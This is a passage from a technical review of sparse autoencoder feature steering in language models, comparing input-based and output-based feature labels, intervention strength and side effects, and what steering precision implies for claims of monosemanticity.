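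Very strong steering can force the model to write the same thing every time, which makes any feature easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at equal strength. They measured strength by the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, which is a measure of how much the two probability distributions differ.

In the layer-32 SAE, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have higher intervention scores, so many features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that people can describe. But the correlation was slight, and it comes from one layer near the end of the model, where features are likely to be closely tied to the next word.

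### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues extended the distinction to every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 100 features at random from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger, and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use $\ell$, the top 20 tokens in the feature's logit lens.

The input score measures how far this list matches the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

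$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that input. They then found the listed token $\ell^*$ that ranked highest in the model's predictions. With $r$ its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary,

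$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

In practice, the rank barely changes the score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps more than 99% of its probability in this formula. Since a neutral prompt makes most listed tokens very unlikely without steering, the output score is close to the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely token on the list. For example, the "hair" feature from layer 22 has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81, so the steered model produces some form of "hair" as its next word about four times in five.

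The scores depended strongly on depth. In the first half of both models, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores were much higher and input scores fell to near zero. In between, both scores were low. Arad and colleagues found that most features scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both.

These results support the view that a feature's label often doesn't describe its effect, but the scores exaggerate the mismatch. To get high values on both scores, a feature must fire on certain tokens and then make tokens from the same list likely to come next. Written text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a feature that helped the model predict ordinary text would rarely do this. For example, a late-layer feature for "hair" should fire on the words that lead up to "hair", such as "brushed her", and this alone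 would give it an input score near 0.

The input score also covers only features tied to particular words. A feature for sarcasm might have an accurate label and a predictable effect but still score near 0 on both measures, because no short list of tokens captures sarcasm. Low scores in the middle layers therefore don't show that the features there have no clear role.

### The "primary" feature

One feature from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires most strongly on the top five tokens in its logit-lens list, which are all forms of "primary". Its input score is therefore 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Arad and colleagues steered the feature while the model continued the sentence "She saw a". The model wrote about a woman in black clothes under weak steering and a teacher under moderate steering. Under strong steering, it repeated "school", with an occasional "education" or "primary".

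One could call the label "the word 'primary'" a failure, because steering with the feature doesn't make the model write "primary" or write about things that come first. The steered text contains only words about schooling, although "primary" has other common continuations, such as "care", "colours" and "election". The feature would be useful for monitoring when the word occurs, but not for making the model use it.

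But the visible effects may all follow from a single change in the model's computation if the feature represents the identity of the current token. Layer 8 is early in a 26-layer model, and later layers need the identity of the last word to predict the next one. Steering the feature makes them treat the last word as "primary", so they often predict "school". This matches how Arad and colleagues describe the strongly steered text. If steering continues at every new token, it would also explain the repetition, because the model would treat each "school" it writes as another "primary" and write "school" again.

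The few features that scored high on both measures behave similarly. Steering a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses". Steering one for "long" produced "term", and steering one for "missions" produced "statement". Arad and colleagues measured how often the words in the steered text occur next to the feature's top token in ordinary English, compared with chance. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often occur next to their top token, whatever their output score. This comparison covered only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it suggests that the "primary" feature is not an isolated case.

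A simple experiment could test the second reading. Researchers would record the model's next-word predictions twice, once with the prompt's last word replaced by "primary" and no steering, and once with the original word and the feature steered. If the two sets of predictions matched closely, steering the feature would have the same effect as reading the word. If steering raised the probability of "school" much more than the real word does, or changed predictions that the real word doesn't affect, the feature would have some other effect as well.

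If they matched, whether the feature had a single effect would depend on where one measured it. In the layers just after the intervention, it would change one concept, the identity of the current word. In the model's output, it would change the probabilities of "school", "care" and many other words, and probes for education, health and politics might detect several effects. The label would be accurate, but readers would need to know that it describes the current word, not the next one.

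### Choosing features by their output score

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score can be used to find the features that work for steering. They used AxBench, a public benchmark of steering methods that assigns an SAE feature to each of a large set of concepts. Its steering score is the same kind that Wang and colleagues used. The table shows the average steering score in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B when Arad and colleagues kept only features above a given output score.

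| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe compares their filtered scores with the SAE scores published in AxBench, which were lower than even the unfiltered SAE scores in Arad and colleagues' own runs.

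The filter also drops concepts whose features have low output scores from the average. The result therefore means that the remaining features steer better, not that SAEs can steer towards more concepts. The published scores of competing methods cover all the concepts. Among those methods, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07 in both layers, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept, scored about 0.6.

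In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used better labels and feature selection to bring SAE steering close to the LoRA baseline. Prompting still did better, and the output score contributed only a modest gain.

The benefit of filtering on the output score may not carry over to smaller models. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B by their steering scores, averaged over different levels of strictness. A filter based on the paper's own descriptions of each feature's inputs and outputs did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering on the output score. By those figures, filtering on the output score did about 6% worse than keeping every feature.

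### Writing labels from outputs

If a label written from inputs misses the effect, one can write the label from outputs instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of information for the labelling model:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly, which is the standard method.
- **VocabProj** uses the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit-lens list, 50 from each end.
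- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random passages with and without amplifying the feature, and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average.

Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes how the later layers respond. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods, either by giving the labelling model all the raw evidence at once or by joining the finished labels.

They tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, they amplified the feature at four strengths while the model continued three short prompts, and did the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge model then read the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set produced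 by amplifying the labelled feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

For the SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from the logit lens and 54.9% for labels from token changes. On the input test, labels from activating texts did better than the other two, at about 57%. Combining activating texts with one of the output-based token lists raised the input score to 67%, and the best combination reached about 66% on the output test. The pattern was similar across the four models tested, so labels based on inputs and outputs evidently contain different information.

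The output scores are low even for the best labels. If the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses at random, a pass rate of 49.2% means it recognised them for about 24% of the features, and a pass rate of 66% means about 49%. Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy, and part from features whose effects no short description captures.

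The logit-lens labels improved with layer depth. This fits the "primary" feature, whose list contains the word it detects rather than the one it promotes. For MLP features, the best output scores were only about 45% to 50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream gradually, which may make its features harder to steer with.

They also compared the labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. For 41% of the features, the input label (from activating texts) matched the output label (from the logit lens). For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the two labels described different aspects that combined into a fuller account. The labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. For example, one feature fired on mentions of notable places, organisations and events but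 promoted words about self-reflection and purpose.

A feature's inputs and outputs are related closely enough that one can sometimes be used to find the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that a public database listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its collection activated them. They wrote about 1,600 prompts per feature, based on its output-based labels and the tokens it promotes, and activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Some successes may be accidental, because any activation among so many prompts counted.

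### Scoring purity and faithfulness separately

A feature's label can fail in several ways, and a single score mixes them together. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore score four properties:

- **Clarity** is high if texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness** is high if, in natural text, the feature is more active where the concept is present than where it is absent.
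- **Purity** is high if strong activations occur only where the concept is present.
- **Faithfulness** is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The first three concern inputs. For faithfulness, Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's highest activation by several factors, have the model continue random texts, and let another model judge what share of the continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is that share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the largest share at any factor, then

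$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If 10% of continuations mention the concept without the feature and 28% do so at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9, or 0.2.

They scored 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average scores for labels from a public database, from the words most distinctive of the feature's activating texts, from the logit lens, and from their own improved version of the standard method.

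| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Logit lens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Improved activating-text method | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Purity and faithfulness are on different scales, so a purity of 0.69 and a faithfulness of 0.21 do not by themselves show that features are purer than they are faithful. Comparisons within a column are more informative. Improved labels based on activating texts scored better than the public database's labels on all three input measures, but the same on faithfulness. Logit-lens labels were the most faithful, by 0.08. That margin is not large, since the improved labels' faithfulness was 0.17 instead of 0.21 in another of Puri and colleagues' comparisons.

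Other improvements to the labelling process had the same result. Replacing the labelling model with progressively stronger ones, from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, raised purity from 0.35 to 0.73 but faithfulness only from 0.10 to 0.17. Most of that small gain came from replacing the weakest model, which often failed to produce usable labels. Showing the labelling model twenty worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19. Describing a feature's inputs more carefully therefore seems unlikely to describe its effects much better.

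Low faithfulness has at least two possible causes. The feature may promote a concept other than the one in its label, and a better label would then help, as it did with the logit lens. Or the feature may have no strong, recognisable effect on the text that any label could describe. The highest average in the table is only 0.29, which suggests that the second cause is common, at least under this test. Puri and colleagues also warn that the measure works poorly for features that suppress a concept, and that they did not check whether the steered text still made sense.

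The averages do not show whether the features with the purest activations were also the most faithful, the comparison that matters most for claims of monosemanticity.

### How much a better label explains

A better label can turn some apparent side effects into expected ones. Anthropic's feature for opposition to abortion also raised the share of anti-immigration answers. If the label were "fires on opposition to abortion and promotes socially conservative opinions", both effects would be expected.

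Liu and colleagues built an agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments, to write such two-sided labels. It proposes a description of a feature's inputs, a description of its outputs and an account of how they are connected, then tests all three and revises any that fail. Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 ended up with input and output descriptions that both passed. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of these 215 features. For 64%, the concepts differed but had a plausible connection, and for 7%, Liu and colleagues found no connection.

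For instance, a feature that fired on tourism promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, and one that fired on trucks promoted "freight" and "loading". A test that steered either feature and checked only for its input concept would make the feature look weaker and messier than it is. Among the 7% was a feature that fired on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A new label could describe that effect, but the effect still wouldn't be part of the concept of progress.

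The 64% is probably an upper limit on what this explanation covers in that sample, because plausible connections are easy to find. Liu and colleagues' connected pairs include a feature that fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Two researchers who rated 40 features without seeing the system's scores agreed with its verdicts on more than 90%, so the judgments were not arbitrary. But people can agree that a connection makes sense even if the model hasn't learned it.

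Input-based labels can also predict effects well if researchers choose the features carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, instead of asking a language model for them. They looked for features whose activity on the posts best matched a tag such as "baseball". They used only tags that occurred at least 50 times and kept the 50 best matches from each site. When they steered these features in Gemma-2-9B, the model included the tagged concept almost as reliably as when they asked for it in the prompt. Most of this result held even when they selected features without the output score.

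This result suggests that poor labels explain some of the disappointing steering results, and that descriptions of a feature's inputs can be of some use in predicting its effects. But the 50 matches came from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and AxBench's ratings, like those of Wang and colleagues, do not measure selectivity.

Label errors cannot explain the low selectivity that Mueller and colleagues measured, because their test used known concept values instead of written labels and counted the changes in all of those values. Renaming a feature would change which effect counts as the target, but the feature would still have its other effects. A fixed label also cannot describe effects that vary with context, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that few features shift the logits in a consistent direction.

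Researchers can always extend a feature's label until it covers everything the feature does. "Promotes lighthouses, the past tense and French" might describe the hypothetical lighthouse feature perfectly and predict the results of steering, but it lists three concepts. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that a feature encoding several unrelated topics can score well under their method if the label lists them all. An accurate label is therefore evidence that researchers understand the feature, but not that the feature has a single effect.

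One safeguard would be to limit the label's length and test it on effects that the labelling model has not seen. A researcher could write a label of a few words from the feature's effects on one set of prompts, then ask a judge to predict which concepts will and will not change on a different set. Existing output tests check only whether the steered text fits the label, so a label can score well by capturing the main effect even if it leaves out the rest.

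Labels written from outputs also depend on how strongly the researcher steers the feature. A labelling model might have called the "primary" feature "teachers" if it was given only the moderately steered text, and "school" if it was given only the strongly steered text.

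## How the strength and type of intervention change the result

As the "primary" feature shows, a feature's apparent effect depends partly on the dose. Researchers often use large doses. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered at plus and minus twice each feature's peak activation so that the effects would be easy to judge. Ordinary text almost never activates a feature that strongly, so a side effect that appears only at such doses may come from the intervention rather than the feature.

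### Why side effects can outgrow the intended effect

In the earlier overlap example, steering a feature to 20 changed the input of the most affected of 65,000 unrelated readers by about 2, which is below its threshold of 5. Steering to 100 adds about 10 to that reader's input, so it fires. The number of unrelated readers that fire grows much faster than the steering strength. If the overlaps are random and the readers' inputs are otherwise near zero, almost none of the 65,000 fire at a strength of 50, about 20 fire at 70, and about 500 fire at 100.

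A Taylor expansion shows the same pattern in the logits. For a push of size $\alpha$ along the decoder direction $d$, the logit of token $t$ is approximately

$$\ell_t(x + \alpha d) \approx \ell_t(x) + \alpha\, g_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 h_t,$$

where $g_t = \nabla \ell_t(x)\cdot d$ is the slope of the logit along $d$ and $h_t = d^{\top}\nabla^2 \ell_t(x)\, d$ is its curvature. The slope is large for the tokens the feature is supposed to promote. For an unrelated token it may be close to zero, so the curvature term makes up most of the side effect, and this term grows with the square of the dose.

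Suppose the intended token's logit has a slope of 0.1, an unrelated token's logit has a slope of 0.002, and both have a curvature of 0.0004. At a dose of 20, the intended logit rises by 2.08 and the unrelated one by 0.12. At a dose of 100, they rise by 12 and 2.2. The fivefold increase in dose makes the intended effect about 6 times as large and the side effect about 18 times as large.

The expansion holds only for moderate $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is very large, the model's normalisation matters more. As $\alpha$ grows, the rescaled activation vector approaches $d$, so the prompt affects it less and less. This may be one reason why strongly steered models repeat a single word whatever the question.

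The curvature may also be small in practice, as the nearly additive effects in Mueller and colleagues' pair tests suggest. But those tests could not detect curvature along a single feature's direction, because it would alter the feature's effect by the same amount whether the feature was changed alone or as part of a pair.

### What each intervention tests

The common interventions differ in how far they move the activation vector along $d_i$. In the table, $f_i(x')$ is the feature's activation on another input.

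| Intervention | Change along $d_i$ | What it tests | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction | $\alpha$ | What a push in this direction can cause | Overstates the feature's role if the dose is unnatural |
| Clamping | $c - f_i(x)$ | What happens if the feature has the same value on every token | The same, and it activates the feature where it is normally off |
| Ablation | $-f_i(x)$ | Whether the model depends on the feature in this text | Understates the feature's role if other features carry the same content |
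| Swapping | $f_i(x') - f_i(x)$ | Whether the feature carries the difference between two inputs | Misses anything the two inputs share |

Ablation can miss a feature's role when another feature has the same effect. Suppose two features each add 5 to the logit of the correct token, and without them the model splits its probability evenly between that token and one alternative. With both features, the model gives the correct token a probability of 99.995%. Ablating one lowers this to 99.3%, which looks like almost no effect, but ablating both lowers it to 50%.

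In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used swaps to study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, they ran the model on "The teacher", replaced one feature's activation with its value on "The teachers", and measured how much more likely "are" became relative to "is". The model produces the substituted value on real text, but the other features still represent a singular subject, so the combination may be unnatural. Swapping a feature that is equally active on both phrases has no effect, even if the model needs that feature to choose any verb at all.

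To avoid a separate run for every feature, they estimated each effect by multiplying the slope by the change in activation. The estimates were accurate for most parts of the model, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. At natural strengths, a linear approximation therefore captures most of a feature's effect in much of the model. Steering at several times the maximum activation is well outside the range they tested.

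Replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction introduces a further error. Marks and colleagues found that leaving out the reconstruction errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared the effect of the reconstruction with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstruction altered next-token predictions much more than a change in a uniformly random direction. Its effect was generally closer to that of a change in a direction with the same statistics as real activations, although this varied by layer. Adding the error back, as Templeton and colleagues did, avoids this disruption.

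### Plateaus and sensitive directions

The threshold example assumed that small leaks don't affect the model's output, and there is some evidence for this. When researchers push a model's activations a short distance, the output often barely changes, but beyond a certain distance it changes quickly. They call the range where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 small by lengths from 0 to 101. The average distance between two real activation vectors there is about 82. When they pushed along the direction of the SAE's reconstruction error, the predictions typically changed little at first and then roughly in proportion to the length. They also pushed along the decoder directions of features that were inactive in the text, as steering often does. These directions changed the output more than uniformly random ones did. Some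 SAEs' directions had larger effects than random directions that matched the covariance of real activations, and others had smaller effects. Directions from sparser SAEs had more effect.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* and similar work showed only that feature directions can change a model's behaviour. These comparisons suggest that any perturbation of similar size that resembles the model's real activations would cause part of that change. We can attribute a side effect to a particular feature only if it is larger than, or different from, the effect of such a perturbation.

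Other experiments find that changes along SAE directions affect the model more than random changes do. For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey ablated or doubled naturally active features in a four-layer transformer and compared the rise in the model's loss with that from random changes of the same size. He concluded from these preliminary results that features are "high-leverage" ways to influence the output. Lee and Heimersheim note that ablation did much more damage than doubling, although both move the activation vector the same distance in opposite directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that pushes towards artificial activations built from SAE features changed the output more than random pushes did. Artificial activations that reproduced the relationships between features behaved more like real ones, so a feature's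 effect may depend on which others are active with it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the model responds to feature directions specifically. They rotated activations in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of the two, and measured how far they could rotate before leaving the plateau. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if the model responds only to the overall size of the change, after allowing for its sensitivity to each direction. If the model responds more to the individual directions than to their mixtures, $p$ is higher.

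For pairs of SAE directions, $p$ averaged 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47), compared with 2.03 for random directions. Under the paper's model, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one of them to leave the plateau, which is only about 4% larger at $p = 2.28$. The network therefore responds slightly differently to these directions than to their mixtures, but a large push would leave the plateau in either case.

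The SAE test covered only the 33 most active features in one early layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect general robustness to disturbance rather than a mechanism for suppressing interference. In preliminary searches, they found directions with high exponents that did not behave like features.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, an undated forum post, argues that an SAE might find a feature because a concept is common in the SAE's training text, even if the model doesn't use it. If the model's output is sensitive to a direction, that is some evidence that the model does use it. But these sensitivity tests measure how much the output changes, not which concepts change, so a sensitive direction could still have many side effects.

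### The same feature at several strengths

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose effect changed in kind as the steering strength increased. The feature responds most strongly to disclaimers in which the model describes itself as an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the researchers added 500 times the feature's direction, the model tended to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000 times, the disclaimers disappeared. Both additions are very large, since the activation vector at that layer has an average length of about 1,577.

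In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, pushing against a feature's direction with a coefficient of −200 replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", with no signs of broken text. Such switches may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent case, because interventions strong enough to change the style had already damaged the text.

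They also found that standard checks for broken text miss much of this damage. In some conditions, tests for repeated phrases and very short answers detected no breakdown even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. An apparent side effect in such text may simply be a sign that the model is failing.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then compared suppressing one feature with suppressing three at once. Suppressing any one of the three with a coefficient of −500 left the model's recipes and instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced some of the content with placeholder words. They conclude that the features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary. The result does not show that recipes normally depend on these features, so it can't be taken as an example of the redundancy that ablation misses. The researchers had selected the features for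 being more active on introspective answers than on recipes, and subtracting a large fixed amount from a barely active feature pushes it strongly in the opposite direction rather than ablating it.

The joint push was also larger than any single one. To control for size, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with 50 random directions that distorted the activation vector by the same amount. Their detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 jointly steered answers but only 6 of 2,400 randomly steered ones, so the damage depended on direction as well as size. However, they drew the random directions uniformly, which Lee and Heimersheim showed to be a weak baseline. Directions that match real activations might have done more damage.

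Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the kind of steering in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering it with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other examples were less predictable:

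- **Strength.** A feature for coffee's effects on health produced "coffee" at a coefficient of 5, switched to "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and began to break the grammar at 8. A tennis feature made the model name soccer as its favourite sport at 1 and tennis at 2.
- **Layer.** Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. Middle layers worked best.
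- **Context.** A feature labelled as references to drinks did not activate on "coffee" alone, but did activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Suppressing a feature labelled as exposure to hazards also removed the word "exposure" from a passage about photography.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and say that they did not have the resources for a representative test. They also sampled the text with one fixed random seed, and even a tiny change in the probabilities can then lead to a different first word. The switch from baseball to soccer may therefore be weak evidence about the tennis feature's effect. More generally, they argue that Anthropic's usable range for steering, where exam accuracy holds up, shows only that steering has not damaged the model, because accuracy would also hold up for a feature that does almost nothing.

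The weak effects in late layers seem to conflict with the results of Arad and colleagues, whose output scores were highest there. The difference may come from the strength of the intervention. Ronge and colleagues found that activations grow larger in deeper layers, so the same coefficient is a smaller intervention relative to the feature's usual activity. Arad and colleagues scaled their intervention to the largest activation on the input. Depth itself may still matter, since Danilov and colleagues scaled to each feature's peak activation and saw little effect at layer 29 of a 34-layer model. Khan and colleagues found that 46% of their refusal features in layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B did not reach the target effect at any coefficient they tried, compared with 3% in layer 20.

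Coefficients are hard to compare between models, and even between studies of the same layer. A coefficient of 10 is about 29% of the average length of the activation vector in the Llama layer that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied, but about 1% in their Gemma layer. They used coefficients of up to 400 in that Gemma layer, while Khan and colleagues used at most 20 there and still had to discard about 24% of the outputs as degenerate, so the two papers probably use different units. Reporting the strength of an intervention both as a multiple of the feature's natural activation and as a share of the activation vector's length would make such results comparable.

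### Removing features at their natural strength

Marks and colleagues tested whether people can predict what will happen when they remove features from a classifier. They trained classifiers on top of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

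SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) begins by finding the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy, which numbered 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers then inspected each feature's activating texts and direct effects on the output logits to judge whether it was relevant to the profession. They ablated the 55 Pythia features and 43 Gemma features that they considered irrelevant, most notably those connected to gender. Afterward, they could retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

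The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender. A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
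| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

Removing the chosen features almost eliminated the classifiers' reliance on gender and improved their accuracy on profession, while removing random features changed nothing. The researchers' judgments therefore predicted the intervention's effect well. They based those judgments on the tokens each feature promotes as well as on its activations.

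SHIFT requires no choice of dose because it only removes existing activity. Even so, the ablations in Gemma damaged the classifier's performance, which recovered only with retraining. Removing 43 features at once can also leave an unnatural combination of features. The experiment tracked two concepts and ablated the features as a group, so it provides little evidence about whether any one of them has a single effect. Some may also have affected tense or style, which neither score would measure.

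### Separating the dose from the feature

The Taylor expansion suggests a way to find out how much of a side effect comes from the dose. Researchers could steer a feature at several strengths and divide the change in an unrelated logit by the change in the intended one. With $u$ for the unrelated token and $v$ for the intended one, the ratio is

$$\frac{g_u + \frac{1}{2}\alpha h_u}{g_v + \frac{1}{2}\alpha h_v},$$

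which approaches $g_u/g_v$ as the dose approaches zero. Any side effect that remains in this limit comes from the model's linear response to the feature in that context. The rest comes from the dose.

The strength of the intervention could plausibly explain the drift from coffee to tea, the repeated words under strong steering, and some of the low selectivity that Mueller and colleagues measured at five times the maximum activation. But if these side effects came mainly from fixed overlaps between directions, a weaker intervention would shrink both terms of the selectivity ratio together, and selectivity would hardly improve.

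Hoang and colleagues ablated features at their natural strength and found effects that depended on context, so the strength of the intervention cannot explain those effects. Even perfectly calibrated steering would pass through later layers that respond differently in each context.

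## Whether steering precision should test claims of monosemanticity

A feature can have an accurate label and still change several concepts when a researcher steers it at a modest strength. Whether this counts against calling the feature monosemantic depends on which claim people mean by the word, and they use it for at least three. Steering results have different implications for each.

### Three claims behind one word

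The *detection claim* is that a feature is active only on inputs that involve one concept. Steering results cannot refute it, because steering sets the feature's activation directly, bypassing the encoder. Steering can at most suggest where to look for counterexamples. If steering the hypothetical lighthouse feature makes the model write French, a researcher might check whether the feature is weakly active on French text that never mentions lighthouses. Such activity would refute the claim.

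The *writing claim* is that the feature's decoder direction adds one concept to the activation vector, so that later layers respond as though that concept were more strongly present. Steering within the feature's usual range would count against this claim if it also changed an unrelated concept in the layers just after the intervention, and did so more than a comparable random change to the activation vector. Changes in the final output are weaker evidence, because one change in the middle of the model can have many effects by the end, as may be the case with the "primary" feature.

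The *mechanism claim* is that the feature is one unit of the model's computation, with a single role that explains all its effects. Several results would count against it. If ablating the feature where it is naturally active changes nothing, the model probably doesn't use it, unless other features carry the same content. If the feature has unrelated effects in different contexts and no single operation explains them, it is probably a mixture. If a researcher has to change a dozen features together to steer the concept, the group is a better candidate for the unit than any one feature.

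A feature can satisfy one claim of monosemanticity and fail another. The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks impure as a detector but seems to perform one operation. The "reputation" feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model write about one concept, but what the feature detects has no simple description. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* similarly distinguishes among what a feature detects, whether it matters causally, and how its effects vary across contexts.

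### The case for the test

Mueller and colleagues predicted from activation scores that steering would have few side effects, but it had many. If activation scores can miss this much entanglement, researchers need to intervene on the features to find it.

One objection is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features, since the features that best detect a concept are seldom the ones that best promote it. In another version of their paper, which largely answers this objection, they chose each feature by its estimated effect on a probe for the concept, calculated as the feature's activation times the slope of the probe's output. Mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve settings and 0.62 in the other. The best single feature reached 2.74, so fairly selective features exist, but they were not typical even when features were chosen by their effects.

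A defender of the activation scores can argue that each feature did respond to one concept, at least among the four tested, and that the mistake was to predict the results of steering from this. If so, the scores support the claim about what the features detect, but they give no assurance about the effects of steering.

A more general argument is that causal claims need interventions, because activation tests do not cover the decoder direction. This is a good reason to measure a feature's effects, but it does not by itself justify requiring those effects to be precise. If ablating a feature makes the model worse at predicting text about lighthouses, the feature affects those predictions, even if it also affects others.

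Mueller and colleagues argue for precision by treating steering as a test of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the separate mechanisms of a system neither influence nor inform one another. In a house, for example, turning up the heating should not change how the light switches work. If tense and scientific subject matter are separate variables in a language model, someone who has isolated the variable for science should be able to change it without disturbing tense. On this view, a feature isolates a variable only if steering it leaves separate variables unchanged, so a feature that changes both tense and subject matter is a mixture of two variables.

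However, the principle concerns mechanisms, not values. Changing a variable should change everything that depends on it, but not how other variables respond to their own causes. For example, turning up a thermostat also dries laundry faster, but the thermostat is still one device. Similarly, the model's use of the passive voice may depend on scientific subject matter, if the model has learned how scientists write. Low selectivity therefore violates the principle only for concepts that do not depend on each other inside the model, and nobody has established which concepts those are.

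### The case against the test

The simplest objection is that a detector's purity depends only on which inputs it responds to. Pushing a pressure gauge's needle by hand, for example, doesn't show whether the gauge measures pressure accurately.

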